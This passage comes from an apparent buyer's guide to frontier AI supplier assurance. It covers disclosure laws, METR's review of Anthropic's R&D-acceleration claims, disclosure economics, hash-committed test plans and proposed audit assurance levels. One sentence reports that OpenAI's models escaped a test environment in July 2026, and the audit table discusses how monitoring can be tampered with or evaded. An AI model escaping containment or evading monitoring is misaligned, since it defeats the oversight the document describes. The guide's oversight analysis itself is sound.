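| California: SB 53 | The safety framework, with reasons for material changes; a report with each new frontier model, covering risk assessments and the role of outside evaluators | Summaries of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months; critical safety incidents, within 15 days | Yes, with civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation; reasonable statements made in good faith are exempt |
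| New York: RAISE Act | The safety framework | Critical safety incidents, within 72 hours | Yes, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones |
| EU: AI Act and code of practice | A summary of the training content; under the code, summaries of the framework and model report where these help to manage systemic risk | Technical documentation on request; under the code, the full framework and model report; serious incidents | Yes, if the supplier gives the Commission incorrect, incomplete or misleading information; up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

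California's ban on false statements covers what a supplier tells the public about catastrophic risk and how well it follows its own framework. Breaking a published promise can also lead to a penalty. This makes a published framework somewhat better evidence than it was in 2025, though a $1 million penalty is small for a company with revenue in the billions. Only the state's attorney general can bring a case, so a customer that relied on a false statement would have to use its contract or another law.

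SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. A model that leaves the worst allegation out of a bank's complaint summaries falls far below that threshold. Other laws may adopt a similar definition, since Anthropic (2026) recommended one in June in its *Advanced AI Framework*, a proposal for legislation. Its proposed rules would apply to models trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's figure, if the developer also earns over $500 million a year from AI or spends over $1 billion on research. These rules would cover more models, but the definition would still exclude the failures that most buyers will meet.

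Little of what suppliers must disclose reaches buyers. For example, Californian officials receive incident reports in confidence and, from 2027, will publish an annual summary without companies' names. A buyer could learn from the summary that several suppliers had serious incidents, but would have to ask its own supplier whether it was among them.

European authorities get the fullest documents. A supplier that has signed the safety chapter gives the Commission's AI Office a report on its model, including its risk assessment, its safeguards and its case for release. The public may get a summary, from which the supplier can remove sensitive commercial information. Under the AI Act, firms that build a general-purpose model into their own AI systems also have a right to documentation of its capabilities and limits. This right covers a software company that puts GPT or Claude inside a medical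 records product, but generally not a hospital whose staff only use a chat window. A buyer that uses an intermediary should ask whether the intermediary has requested the documents.

Most outside checking currently depends on the supplier's consent. California and New York don't require suppliers to hire outside evaluators, though Illinois will require annual audits from 2028. Signatories of the EU safety chapter generally have to bring in independent evaluators unless, for example, a model is similar to one already shown to be safe.

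### METR's review of Anthropic

METR's review should matter to hospitals and banks, even though few of them will care how fast Anthropic's researchers work, because it is a rare case in which an outsider compared a supplier's public statements with the supplier's own data.

The review concerned a threshold that Anthropic's safety policy sets for AI that speeds up AI development. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the company meets this threshold when two conditions both hold. Anthropic must observe or expect progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and it must be plausible that the cause is AI rather than extra computing power.

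In May 2026, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion on this subject. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of its staff, and METR objected to the sample size and how Anthropic framed the questions. METR also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that research could speed up a great deal before AI fully automated it.

In the public version of its August report, Anthropic said AI had sped up its research by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less certain. There Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and thought it more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would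 have been more informative than "less than two".

METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. Bot Mutiny puts the effort at about two and a half full-time people, or roughly 28 person-weeks. The staff held about fifteen interviews and studied data on computing use, staff numbers, the use of AI inside the company and benchmark scores, including scores for unreleased models. METR did not ask for or receive access to try those models itself, and Anthropic could decline individual requests.

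METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gave the results on 5 November. Most of the team judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 times or 3 times. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration.

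The main public evidence is an index that combines many benchmarks. Anthropic's scores on it rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the estimate falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included.

An outsider could not have reached the same result from released models alone. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that the public models could also fit a different explanation, that Anthropic made a single jump with Mythos and otherwise continued at its old pace. The scores of internal models made that explanation much harder to defend.

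METR's companion *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from its models of 15 July had been low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the project, concluded from the published assessment that Anthropic had crossed it.

The public numbers are inconclusive. Two is well inside the confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, and METR used a different baseline from the one in Anthropic's policy. METR acknowledged that Anthropic's progress before late 2025 may have been unusually slow. The acceleration would look smaller if measured against Anthropic's fastest sustained rate of progress.

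In the week of METR's publication, Anthropic wrote in its S-1, the registration document that US securities law requires before a public share sale, that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In an amended S-1 on 10 November, it said it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones, so it did not concede that its August statement had been wrong.

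Investors can sue over material misstatements in an S-1, so a company's lawyers review it more carefully than a blog post. New data or METR's criticism may explain the change in wording equally well. Still, anyone buying from a supplier that has filed an S-1 should compare the risk factors in the filing with the supplier's system cards and ask about every difference.

### How far to trust the result

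Anthropic's August sentence was defensible because its best estimate was below two. But the public got the estimate without the uncertainty around it, which mattered because the figure was so close to the threshold. When a supplier writes that a model is below a limit, the buyer should ask for the estimate, the range around it and the date. "Below two" could mean 1.2 or 1.97, and a supplier at 1.97 may be over the limit by the time the contract is ready.

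An evaluator who saw only the public report could have criticised its reasoning, as METR did in May, but only access to the private version could show that it was less confident. A buyer should therefore check what access an evaluator had before reading the findings. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed another part of the August report for METR, working only from Anthropic's internal version of it, and called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it made no redactions, and the reviewers changed no conclusions.

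Critics of auditors worry most about payment from the company being audited, and Anthropic did not pay METR. METR raised commitments of around $71 million in six months, so it does not need suppliers' fees, but it does need access that only suppliers can give. It says OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon have provided access and free use of their models. Bot Mutiny reports that METR itself warned it could lose future access by criticising redactions. METR also disclosed that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work.

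Midway through the project, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and making models more capable. METR had reached no conclusion on this. Many buyers would have wanted the answer, since a supplier's spending on safety is harder to fake than its policies. The published assessment deserves a B for the claim that Anthropic's progress has accelerated, but it provides no evidence about how Anthropic divided its computing power.

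The redactions are the weakest part of the arrangement. Anthropic could remove any non-public information, and it removed a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR had the right to disclose these removals, and it published a table of what it had seen but could not describe, including estimates of algorithmic progress, possible bottlenecks and forecasts. Readers therefore know what kind of evidence is missing, but METR concedes that they have to take its word for the contents "much more than would be ideal".

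Anthropic's reason for the redactions was that the details could help other developers go faster. Sam McCandlish, the company's responsible scaling officer, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. The reason has some merit, because if rapid progress is dangerous, publishing details that speed it up could add to the danger. Evaluators can also be hacked. METR reported two security incidents in 2026, though it believes the attackers reached nothing sensitive. Mowshowitz would have preferred fewer redactions but accepts them as a condition of getting the assessment at all. He also wants Congress to obtain the full version.

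A supplier could give the same reason for removing evidence that was merely embarrassing, and an outside reader can't tell the difference without seeing the removed text. For a pilot risk report, Anthropic (2025) showed METR all the redacted text and asked it to comment on whether the redactions were appropriate. SB 53 is weaker on this point. It requires a supplier to describe and justify what it removes from its published documents and to keep the full text for five years, but it doesn't require an outsider to check the justification.

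A forecast of the next model's abilities might well help a competitor. But a competitor would learn almost nothing about training a better model from how many times managers overrode a release gate, or how many hours passed between an alert and a response. If a supplier says it withholds those figures because they could speed up its competitors, the buyer should ask how.

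## What further evidence could a supplier credibly disclose?

A supplier that wants a contract will call its release gate strict even if the gate has never stopped anything. A careless supplier can make this claim as easily as a careful one, so the claim alone gives a buyer no reason to believe it. Economists have studied this problem since the 1970s, mostly using the examples of job applicants and used cars, and much of what they found applies to frontier AI.

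### Why believe a seller?

Spence (1973), in *Job Market Signaling*, considered employers who can't see how productive an applicant will be but can see the applicant's education. In his example, some applicants are worth 1 to the employer and others are worth 2. The less productive applicants pay y for y units of education, and the more productive ones pay only y/2. The employer offers a wage of 2 to anyone with at least y* units and 1 to everyone else. The less productive applicants then skip education if

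1 > 2 − y*, that is, y* > 1,

and the more productive ones get it if

2 − y*/2 > 1, that is, y* < 2.

Any requirement between 1 and 2 sorts the applicants correctly, even though education makes nobody more productive in this example. If education cost both groups the same, no requirement would sort them, because everyone would make the same choice.

A safety policy takes a careless supplier about as much effort to write as a careful one, and an audit fee is about the same for both, so neither helps a buyer tell them apart. A buyer could instead choose three past releases and ask to read the records of how the supplier approved them. Providing those records would take a careful supplier a few days of staff time, but could lose a careless one the contract. Lengthening a questionnaire may not help buyers distinguish between suppliers. In Spence's hiring model, raising the education requirement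 from 1.1 to 1.9 sorts applicants no better, and productive applicants have to get more education.

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, asked what a buyer should conclude when a seller says little. He imagined a seller who can be vague but can't lie about how many apples are in a box that holds up to 100. If the seller promises at least six apples, the buyer should conclude that the box holds exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said seven. If the seller says nothing, the buyer should expect an empty box. The seller foresees this and states the exact number. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same result for a salesman with several pieces of data about a product. The buyer assumes the worst about anything the salesman leaves out, so the salesman does best to disclose everything.

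On this reasoning, a supplier whose managers never overrode a release gate would publish that fact. A supplier with one override would then disclose it so that buyers didn't assume there were more, and so on until only the worst supplier stayed silent. Economists call this unraveling. It has not happened with override counts, which frontier AI suppliers rarely mention, and it often fails in other markets. Dranove and Jin (2010), in *Quality Disclosure and Certification*, note that restaurants usually did not disclose their hygiene reports until regulators required it.

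### When silence proves little

For unraveling to work, the buyer has to notice that something is missing. Milgrom's result assumes that the buyer can verify even the statement "I have reported everything I know". When the buyer can take in only a few pieces of data, the salesman shows the most favourable ones. Suppose a supplier made twenty release decisions and followed its procedure in ten of them. If the supplier chooses five records to show, all five will be clean. If the buyer chooses five at random, the chance that all five are clean is

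(10/20) × (9/19) × (8/18) × (7/17) × (6/16) ≈ 0.016.

The supplier also has to have the information. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers hold back facts whose release would not reduce their firm's earnings. As *Certification Design with Common Values* summarises his result, if some sellers don't know their own quality, sellers of low quality keep quiet and pass for uninformed. A simple case gives an idea of how much cover this provides. Suppose the quality of suppliers' records runs evenly from 0 to 1, a share p of suppliers keep no records, and buyers credit every silent supplier with the average quality of the silent group. Suppliers with records then stay silent if their quality is below

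x = √p / (1 + √p).

If a quarter of suppliers keep no records, the worst third of the rest can withhold theirs and pass as having none. Even if only 1% keep none, the worst 9% of the rest can do this. A buyer should therefore ask whether the supplier keeps a record before asking to see it. A supplier that says it has never recorded its overrides avoids disclosing a bad number, but admits that its process is below level 3.

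Buyers also have to be suspicious enough about what a supplier doesn't disclose. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) had people play a simple disclosure game. Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld the rest, and many receivers were not sceptical enough about what was withheld unless they got repeated feedback. A purchasing team that chooses a frontier AI supplier every two or three years gets hardly any such feedback.

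Market incentives can also discourage disclosure. Dranove and Jin describe a model in which two competing sellers both keep quiet even though disclosure is free, because letting buyers compare quality would intensify price competition. A supplier with a good result this year may also fear having to publish a worse one next year. And if one supplier published how often its models misbehave, customers might grow wary of every supplier's models, which is how Dranove and Jin explain cigarette makers' reluctance to discuss long-term harm. Silence about a release gate is therefore weaker evidence of a poor result than a missing label on a box of apples. It counts most against a supplier that clearly has the answer and could disclose it easily without endangering anyone.

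Grossman suggests that sellers offer a warranty when buyers can't check quality. Few people can judge how well a car is built, but anyone can see whether it breaks down. An AI supplier is unlikely to guarantee a model's answers, because it and the buyer would argue about which answers were wrong. It could more easily guarantee facts about its process, for example by promising a refund whenever it changes a model without notice. A careless supplier would expect to pay out more often, so the offer works as a signal in Spence's sense.

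### Four tests and four grades

This reasoning leads to four tests for any piece of evidence:

- It should be costly to fake. A careless supplier should have to give up far more than a careful one to produce it.
- Someone other than the supplier should be able to check it, even if that person is not the buyer.
- The supplier should fix it before anyone knows the result, as with risk thresholds.
- It should be complete enough to show failures. Five clean records mean little to a buyer who doesn't know how many others exist.

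The evidence grades measure how far a claim has progressed through these tests. The table applies the grades to the claim that the supplier tests the version it sells.

| Grade | Definition | What supports the claim | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| D | Supplier's statement | A sentence in a sales presentation | Almost anything |
| C | Document inspected | A test report with a version number, which the buyer has read | The report may be selective, or the number may not match the product |
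| B | Records tested | An auditor or the buyer's own specialist has matched test logs to the live model, for releases the supplier did not choose | Other releases may differ |
| A | Independently verified over a period | An independent firm has checked every release for a year, sometimes without warning | The supplier may have deceived the firm, or the tests may be poor |

If the supplier picks the sample, the claim stays at grade C. Grades also go out of date, so a B for a model released in March is of little use in judging one released in September. Grades rate the strength of the evidence, so a buyer could have grade A evidence that a supplier's release gate is only at level 1.

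Scores finer than the four maturity levels and four evidence grades can discourage suppliers from taking part. *Coarse Grades* (Harbaugh and Rasmusen, 2014) shows that a certifier can inform the public better by reporting only broad grades, because sellers of middling quality then apply for certification. A supplier with a few late repairs might let an auditor confirm that its incident reviews are at level 3, but refuse if the auditor planned to publish a score of 61 out of 100.

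### Ten records worth asking for

A well-run supplier already keeps most of the records a buyer would want. Several of the records below appear in *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for outside audits of frontier AI companies.

Release decision records show who approved a model, on what evidence and over whose objections. Staff can game these records by writing them after the launch or by having the real argument in a meeting where nobody takes minutes. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors interview staff as well as read decision records, release checklists and escalation logs, so they can compare what people do with what the policy requires.

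A list of releases that the supplier delayed or changed shows whether its safety tests affect its release decisions. But a supplier can set an unrealistic date, miss it for engineering reasons and attribute the delay to safety. The list therefore needs to include the original date, from a document written at the time, and the test result that caused the change.

Counts of policy exceptions are harder to interpret. A supplier may report none because its staff follow the rules, because nobody records exceptions, or because the rules are too loose to need any. The buyer should therefore read the count alongside the policy. A supplier that reports three exceptions, each with a reason and an expiry date, is usually a better prospect than one that reports none under a policy that makes many steps optional.

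A supplier could disclose its planned and actual testing time, which shows whether the launch date cut testing short. The clearest measure is the number of working days between freezing the release candidate and deciding whether to release it. A supplier can inflate that number by counting days it spent on earlier versions, or avoid a shortfall by planning only a week of testing. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) proposes a way to report AI tests that includes a timeline and any otherwise unreported runs on earlier versions.

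Those unreported runs can distort the tests of the final version. Suppose a supplier tests five candidate versions 500 times each, and all five have a true failure rate of 2%. Each version should fail about ten times, but results vary by chance, and the best of the five will fail only about 6.5 times on average. If the supplier reports only that version, it will publish a failure rate of about 1.3%. The supplier could also alter the model after the tests and keep the version name. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors develop a statistical signature for each model, to confirm that customers get the model the auditors examined.

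Safeguard test results over time show whether the supplier is getting better at stopping attacks. If the supplier reruns last year's attacks, which it has since blocked, it can report an attack success rate close to zero while new attacks get through. If it changes the attacks each time, the results aren't comparable. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) cites research showing that comparisons of attack success rates often rest on mismatched or weak measurements. The supplier can avoid both problems by keeping two series of results, one for a fixed set of attacks and one for attacks that outsiders devise before each release.

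A supplier could disclose an incident register that lists what went wrong, why, and how long each repair took. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) recommends public systems for reporting such events, because even perfectly designed policies can't prevent every serious harm. An average repair time can make a supplier look faster than it is if it covers only closed incidents. If a supplier repairs eight incidents in three days each and leaves two open for 200 days, that average is three days. The buyer should also ask how long the unresolved incidents have been open.

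Incident counts, like the failure rates in system cards, favour a supplier that searches less thoroughly for problems. Dranove and Jin describe hospital report cards that encouraged providers to avoid the sickest patients. They also warn that a drug company might study side effects less if it had to disclose everything it found. A buyer can weaken the incentive to search less by asking what share of incidents the supplier found before a customer did, and giving credit for a high share.

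A log of model changes lets a buyer connect a change in behaviour to a date and a test. A supplier can game the log by calling large changes minor, or by recording new models but not new filters. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) encourages researchers to archive everything they send to a model and receive from it, because its behaviour may change while its version name stays the same. A buyer can similarly send the same 200 prompts every week, save the responses, and ask the supplier about any clear shift in them that has no entry in the log.

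Internal audit findings show which weaknesses the supplier already knows about, and their closure dates show whether it deals with them. The usual way to make this record look better is to close a finding when someone writes a repair plan rather than when the repair works. A supplier can also merge an old finding into a new one, which hides how long the problem has been open. An outside auditor can catch both by reopening a sample of closed findings and testing the repairs.

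Records of staff concerns show whether bad news reaches people who can act on it. But managers can keep the number of recorded concerns low by discouraging reports or settling them informally, and outsiders can't tell whether this has happened or staff are simply content. Bommasani and colleagues count whistleblower protection among the main ways to make the industry more open. An auditor can also ask staff in private whether they would trust the reporting channel.

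It is much harder to fake several of these records consistently than to fake one. For example, a fault that a customer reports on 3 May should appear in the incident register, in the log of model changes when the repair goes live, and in the test plan for the next release. To hide one entry, a supplier would have to alter the others, and probably some computer logs too. The buyer can pick one event and ask to see every record of it.

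### How a supplier can seal its test plan

Most of these records describe the past. A supplier can also make a future result more believable by committing to a pass mark before it runs the tests. It may not want to publish its whole test plan, since an attacker could learn what the supplier doesn't test.

A cryptographic hash avoids this problem. A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string, and the same file always gives the same string. The widely used SHA-256 function gives 64 characters. If the supplier changes one digit of its pass mark, it gets a completely different string, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file that gives the original string.

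Suppose a supplier proceeds as follows:

1. On 1 March it finishes a test plan. It will replay 20,000 office tasks with the release candidate and will not release the model if more than 10 results, or 0.05%, are serious failures.
2. It adds a long random number to the file, computes the hash and publishes it the same day through an independent timestamping service.
3. It runs the tests from 8 March to 16 April.
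4. On 20 April it gives an auditor the plan, the random number and the test logs.
5. The auditor recomputes the hash, compares it with the published one, and then compares the plan with the logs.

Without the random number, an outsider who guessed the wording of the plan could hash it with every plausible pass mark and look for a match. Cryptographers call this arrangement a commitment. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026) requires that the published string reveal nothing about the file and that nobody be able to match the same string to two different files. Researchers already use hashes this way. *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026) locked its test specifications with SHA-256 hashes that anyone can recompute.

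If the strings match, the auditor knows that the supplier had this exact plan by 1 March. If the supplier then recorded 14 serious failures, it could not claim that this plan had set the limit at 20. Publishing a hash costs almost nothing, but it keeps a careless supplier from moving the limit after seeing the results.

The match does not prove that the tests began after 1 March. The supplier could have run them in February, seen 14 failures and then committed to a limit of 20. In *Instrument Effects in Language-Model Honesty Evaluation* (2026), the test logs record which version of the test produced them, so anyone forging the order would have to fabricate hours of model output. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) has a neater solution. It registered its plan on 25 March 2026 and then applied it to six models that did not exist on that date. A supplier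 could likewise publish its hash before it finishes training the model.

A matching hash also doesn't prove that the supplier followed the plan. *What You Can't See Is Still What You Learn* (2026) describes an experiment whose protocol the researchers had deposited in advance, with snapshots held by an outside archive. They had planned to keep all results sealed until sixty training runs were complete, but their software evaluated each run as it finished. The researchers disclosed the lapse and reported that it led to no change in the scientific protocol, but checking the protocol's hash would not have revealed the lapse.

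The plan may also be bad. For example, all 20,000 tasks could be easy, or all could be in English. Comparing two strings won't detect such flaws, so someone who understands AI testing has to read and judge the plan.

Finally, this may not be the only plan. The supplier could publish five hashes under different names, run five sets of tests and open only a plan that the model passed. If the model had a 30% chance of passing each set, and the sets were independent, the chance of at least one pass would be

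1 − 0.7^5 ≈ 0.83.

To rule this out, the supplier can list every hash in a numbered public register and agree to open all of them, including those for tests that failed or stopped early. *Scores Alone Do Not Prove Discovery* (2026) has a comparable rule for audits of AI research agents. Starting an audit uses up part of a preset error budget, even if nobody completes the audit. If a supplier allowed itself a 5% total chance of a false pass and divided it equally among five attempts, each attempt could have at most a 1% chance of a false pass.

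If a supplier publishes a hash of its plan but doesn't reveal the plan, its claim stays at D. The claim can rise to B if an auditor matches the plan to the logs, and could rise to A if the supplier registers plans for a year, reveals all of them, and has them all independently checked.

### Who should see which record

Brundage and colleagues argue that publication alone can't produce well-founded trust, because many safety details are legitimately confidential and take expertise to interpret. But a supplier can publish a count, show a buyer the entries behind it, and let an auditor see the underlying files. The table below divides the ten records this way. An auditor would also see everything in the columns to the left, and a regulator could ask for all of it.

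| Record | Public | Buyer, under confidentiality | Auditor only | Regulator only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release decisions | Who has authority to decide | Records for releases the buyer picks, with roles in place of names | Full records and related messages | None |
| Testing time | Planned and actual working days | Days each outside tester had | Time logs | None |
| Delayed or changed releases | Number, with broad reasons | Original dates and the results behind each change | Plans for unreleased models | Details that bear on national security |
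| Exceptions to policy | Number per year | Reasons and expiry dates | Full files | None |
| Tests of the final version | Results and version name | Methods and known gaps | Test questions and logs | Material that could help build weapons |
| Incidents | Number by severity | Causes, repair times and age of open cases | Evidence, with other customers' details removed where possible | Serious cases under official investigation |
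| Internal audit findings | Whom the auditors report to | Number, severity and age | Findings and proof of repair | None |
| Model changes | Dated log | Test results for each change | Technical records | None |
| Safeguard tests | Success rates over time | Results for the buyer's kind of use | Attacks the supplier has blocked | Working attacks that could cause a catastrophe |
| Staff concerns | Number and time to resolve | An anonymised case that changed a decision | Reports, with safeguards for the staff concerned | Reports that staff make directly to the authorities |

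The last column should stay short because a buyer can do very little with it. At best, the buyer learns that the supplier filed something, which leaves the claim at D. Unless the law requires disclosure, even the regulator may get nothing. In one framework that Stelling and colleagues quote, the company promises only to "aim to share relevant information" with governments in some cases, subject to "considerations around proprietary and sensitive information".

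Vishwarupe and colleagues propose a sensible rule for NeurIPS, a leading AI research conference. Authors would disclose their evidence publicly, to confidential reviewers or to nobody, and would have to make weaker claims the more they restricted access. They could include evidence that no outsider could review as context, but not to support a claim that a model is below a danger threshold. A buyer can apply the same rule to its own records. If a supplier won't let anyone examine the evidence that its safeguards are adequate, the buyer should record only that the supplier reports having tested them.

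Vishwarupe and colleagues also expect some authors to ask for more secrecy than their evidence needs, so they would let reviewers challenge those requests. A buyer can ask who, apart from the supplier, agreed that a record was too sensitive to show.

### The supplier's reasons for withholding

Security is a good reason to withhold details that an attacker could use, such as an unrepaired weakness or the exact workings of the supplier's monitoring. Once a weakness has been repaired, there is less reason to withhold its details, so the supplier should be able to give a date for disclosing them. Security hardly ever justifies withholding the number of weaknesses or how long they took to repair.

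The danger of misuse justifies the tightest limits on disclosure. A hospital gains nothing from reading prompts that make a model explain how to grow a pathogen, and it could also leak them. The supplier can still tell the hospital who did the testing, how many attempts they made and how often they succeeded.

Suppliers can fairly treat training methods and the abilities of unreleased models as trade secrets. A launch date is sensitive before the launch, but much less so six months later. Brundage and colleagues point out that companies routinely share sensitive information with financial auditors, potential acquirers and firms that test their security. So a supplier that won't show its gate records to an outside auditor on any terms needs a better argument than commercial secrecy. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) accepts that developers have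 legitimate concerns, but argues that disclosure can also help them, because outsiders may spot weaknesses they missed.

Litigation is the most awkward reason for withholding an incident register. A register that gives the cause of every incident could become evidence against the supplier in court, so its lawyers may tell staff to write less. If buyers press too hard for the full text, the supplier may record less, and its engineers will learn less from their mistakes. A buyer can reduce this risk by asking for dates, effects and repairs, but not for legal analysis of who was at fault. It should not accept litigation as a reason for having no register, since a supplier that can't show it investigated an incident may well look worse in court.

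## How could independent auditors attest to a safety process?

A supplier will show some of its most useful records only to an auditor, but such auditors barely exist yet for frontier AI. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues proposed "frontier AI auditing", in which outside experts with access to confidential information would verify a supplier's claims about safety and security, and judge its systems and practices against relevant standards. Several of them work for organisations that would get more business if such audits became common, so a buyer should treat their case for auditing with a little caution. Even so, their proposal is the most detailed account of what an auditor could and could not find out.

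### Why the audit covers the whole company

An accurate audit of one model can still mislead readers about the company that made it. A supplier runs many models, including research models, previews for partners, versions for particular customers, and internal tools with wider permissions than the public product. The model on sale may be the best controlled of these. An audit limited to ChatGPT, for example, would not have covered the test environment from which OpenAI's models escaped in July 2026.

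Brundage and colleagues give other examples of this mistake, which they call an abstraction error. A supplier can relax a filter or send some requests to a different model, so that an audit from the month before no longer describes what customers use. A model that refuses a harmful request in a chat window may still help with it once software connects it to tools and lets it work for hours. A supplier with a well-guarded public service may also secure its stored weights badly, and a thief who steals them can run the model without the safeguards the auditor reviewed.

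The auditor examines the supplier's models and the systems around them, its computing hardware, and its governance. Records of computing use can reveal a training run that the supplier did not mention. Examining governance helps the auditor decide how far to trust the other evidence, for example by showing who wrote a risk assessment and what they stood to gain from a favourable one.

The proposed scope also suits ordinary buyers better than that of the state laws, because it includes unintended behaviour such as the permanent deletion of critical files, while the laws concentrate on catastrophes. Brundage and colleagues leave out firms that only build on someone else's model, but argue that an audit of such a firm is fully credible only if the underlying model has also been audited. A hospital that buys through such a firm would therefore need to see audits of both the firm and the model.

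### Four levels of assurance

Two auditors can sign similar statements after doing very different amounts of work. The proposal defines four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to make that difference visible. The costs below are the proposal's rough estimates. The dates for the two highest levels assumed large investments starting soon after January 2026.

| Level | Time and cost | What the auditor can see | What the auditor could catch | What could still fool the auditor | When feasible |
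|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1: limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–$600,000 | Several versions of one system, with safeguards on or off; its written reasoning; a few internal documents and interviews | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps between policies and documents | Staff who don't do what the documents describe; any deliberate concealment | Already in use |
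| AAL-2: moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Samples of training and test logs, decision records, past incidents, unredacted safety arguments; staff in several departments | Sloppy work; favourable results picked from many; a live model that differs from the tested one | Problems outside the samples; secret training runs; sophisticated fraud | Early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3: high | Several years; several million dollars a year | All models, training data and relevant internal messages, with authority to examine anything | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Tampering with the monitoring itself; collusion between several parties | Possibly early 2027 |
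| AAL-4: very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Everything above, plus tamper-evident logs, hardware inspections and visits at short notice by several independent teams | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of | Possibly late 2027 |

Brundage and colleagues recommend at least AAL-1 for all frontier AI and want the most advanced companies to reach AAL-2 soon. They describe AAL-1 as the best existing practice at the end of 2025, and one of their examples is METR's review of an Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by its models.

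In an audit at AAL-1, the lowest level, the auditor mostly takes the supplier's word for how the company works. The proposal's sample conclusion for that level is that three weeks of testing found no evidence that a system can reliably assist with novel cyberattacks. For AAL-2, the next level, the sample conclusion is that the auditor reproduced the supplier's own tests and confirmed that the supplier followed its release gate for one deployment. A buyer who wants to score a supplier's process should ask for AAL-2, because an AAL-1 audit can leave the process almost untested.

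METR's stay at Anthropic in the autumn of 2026 falls between the two. METR had access to staff and internal data similar to AAL-2, but it investigated only one question and did not try the models itself. The paper's forecast for AAL-2 was probably a little optimistic.

Neither level protects a buyer from a supplier determined to cheat. That limit is reasonable for most purchases. For a bank, for example, a rushed release is usually a greater risk than a conspiracy to hide one. A government checking a rival power's compliance with a treaty would need AAL-4, which Brundage and colleagues considered infeasible when they wrote.

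### A sample attestation

An AAL describes how thoroughly the auditor investigated, but it doesn't specify what statement the auditor signs. For that statement, a supplier could borrow the form of a SOC 2 report, in which management makes an assertion and an accountant gives an opinion on it. The draft below applies this form to the claim that the supplier released no model before its required tests were complete. The supplier and its figures are invented.

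| Part | Draft |
|---|---|
| Management's assertion | "From 1 January to 31 December 2027, we released 12 models. No customer could use any of them until we had completed every test that our release policy required." |
| Criterion | A release occurs when anyone outside the company, including a preview customer, can first send a request to a new or retrained model. The required tests are those in the policy in force when testing began. A test is complete when it has run to the end on the version that customers receive and a named reviewer has signed the result. |
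| Records examined | Server logs, billing records, version identifiers, every dated edition of the release policy, test logs, signed results and approved exceptions |
| Test | The auditor builds a separate list of models from the server and billing records and compares it with management's 12. For each model, the auditor matches the tested version to the live one and checks that the last signature came before the first outside request. |
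| Opinion | "In our opinion, management's assertion is fairly stated, in all material respects, based on the criterion above." |

If a supplier releases 12 models and each needs eight tests, the auditor can check all 96 results. This avoids the weakness of sampling, where 25 changes can all pass even though many of the others would fail. But it works only if the list of releases is complete, so the auditor should spend much of the time checking the list. Staff might honestly forget a preview they gave to one customer, but the auditor would find it in the server logs.

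Suppose the auditor finds that a preview customer gained access to one model on 3 May, and that the slowest test finished on 9 May. Under the draft criterion, the release counts as early even if an executive had approved it in writing. The auditor would probably give a qualified opinion that names the model and the six-day gap. The supplier could avoid the qualification next year by adding "or an executive approved an exception" to the criterion. Any early release with an executive's approval would then pass, so a buyer should read the criterion before reading the opinion.

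A supplier could also fail three of its eight tests, release the model and still receive a clean opinion on this claim, because the claim covers only whether the tests were completed. It could do the same after cutting its required tests from eight to two. The auditor can expose both by attaching a list of failed tests and a list of the tests that the supplier added or dropped during the year. A second assertion could cover whether the supplier followed its own rule for failed tests.

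### Where a checklist runs out

Accountants need a criterion that different people can apply to the same facts with similar results. Many claims about a safety process meet that condition, but each is similar to another claim that does not.

| Subject | Claim an auditor can check against records | Related claim that needs expert judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Tests | Staff completed every required test on the released version | The tests would reveal a dangerous ability |
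| Thresholds | The supplier set its limits before it saw the results | The limits are strict enough |
| Safeguards | Outside testers had 20 working days to attack the final version | A skilled attacker would fail |
| Incidents | Customers received notice within 72 hours | The repair removed the cause |
| Staff concerns | Managers answered every report within 30 days | Staff feel free to object |
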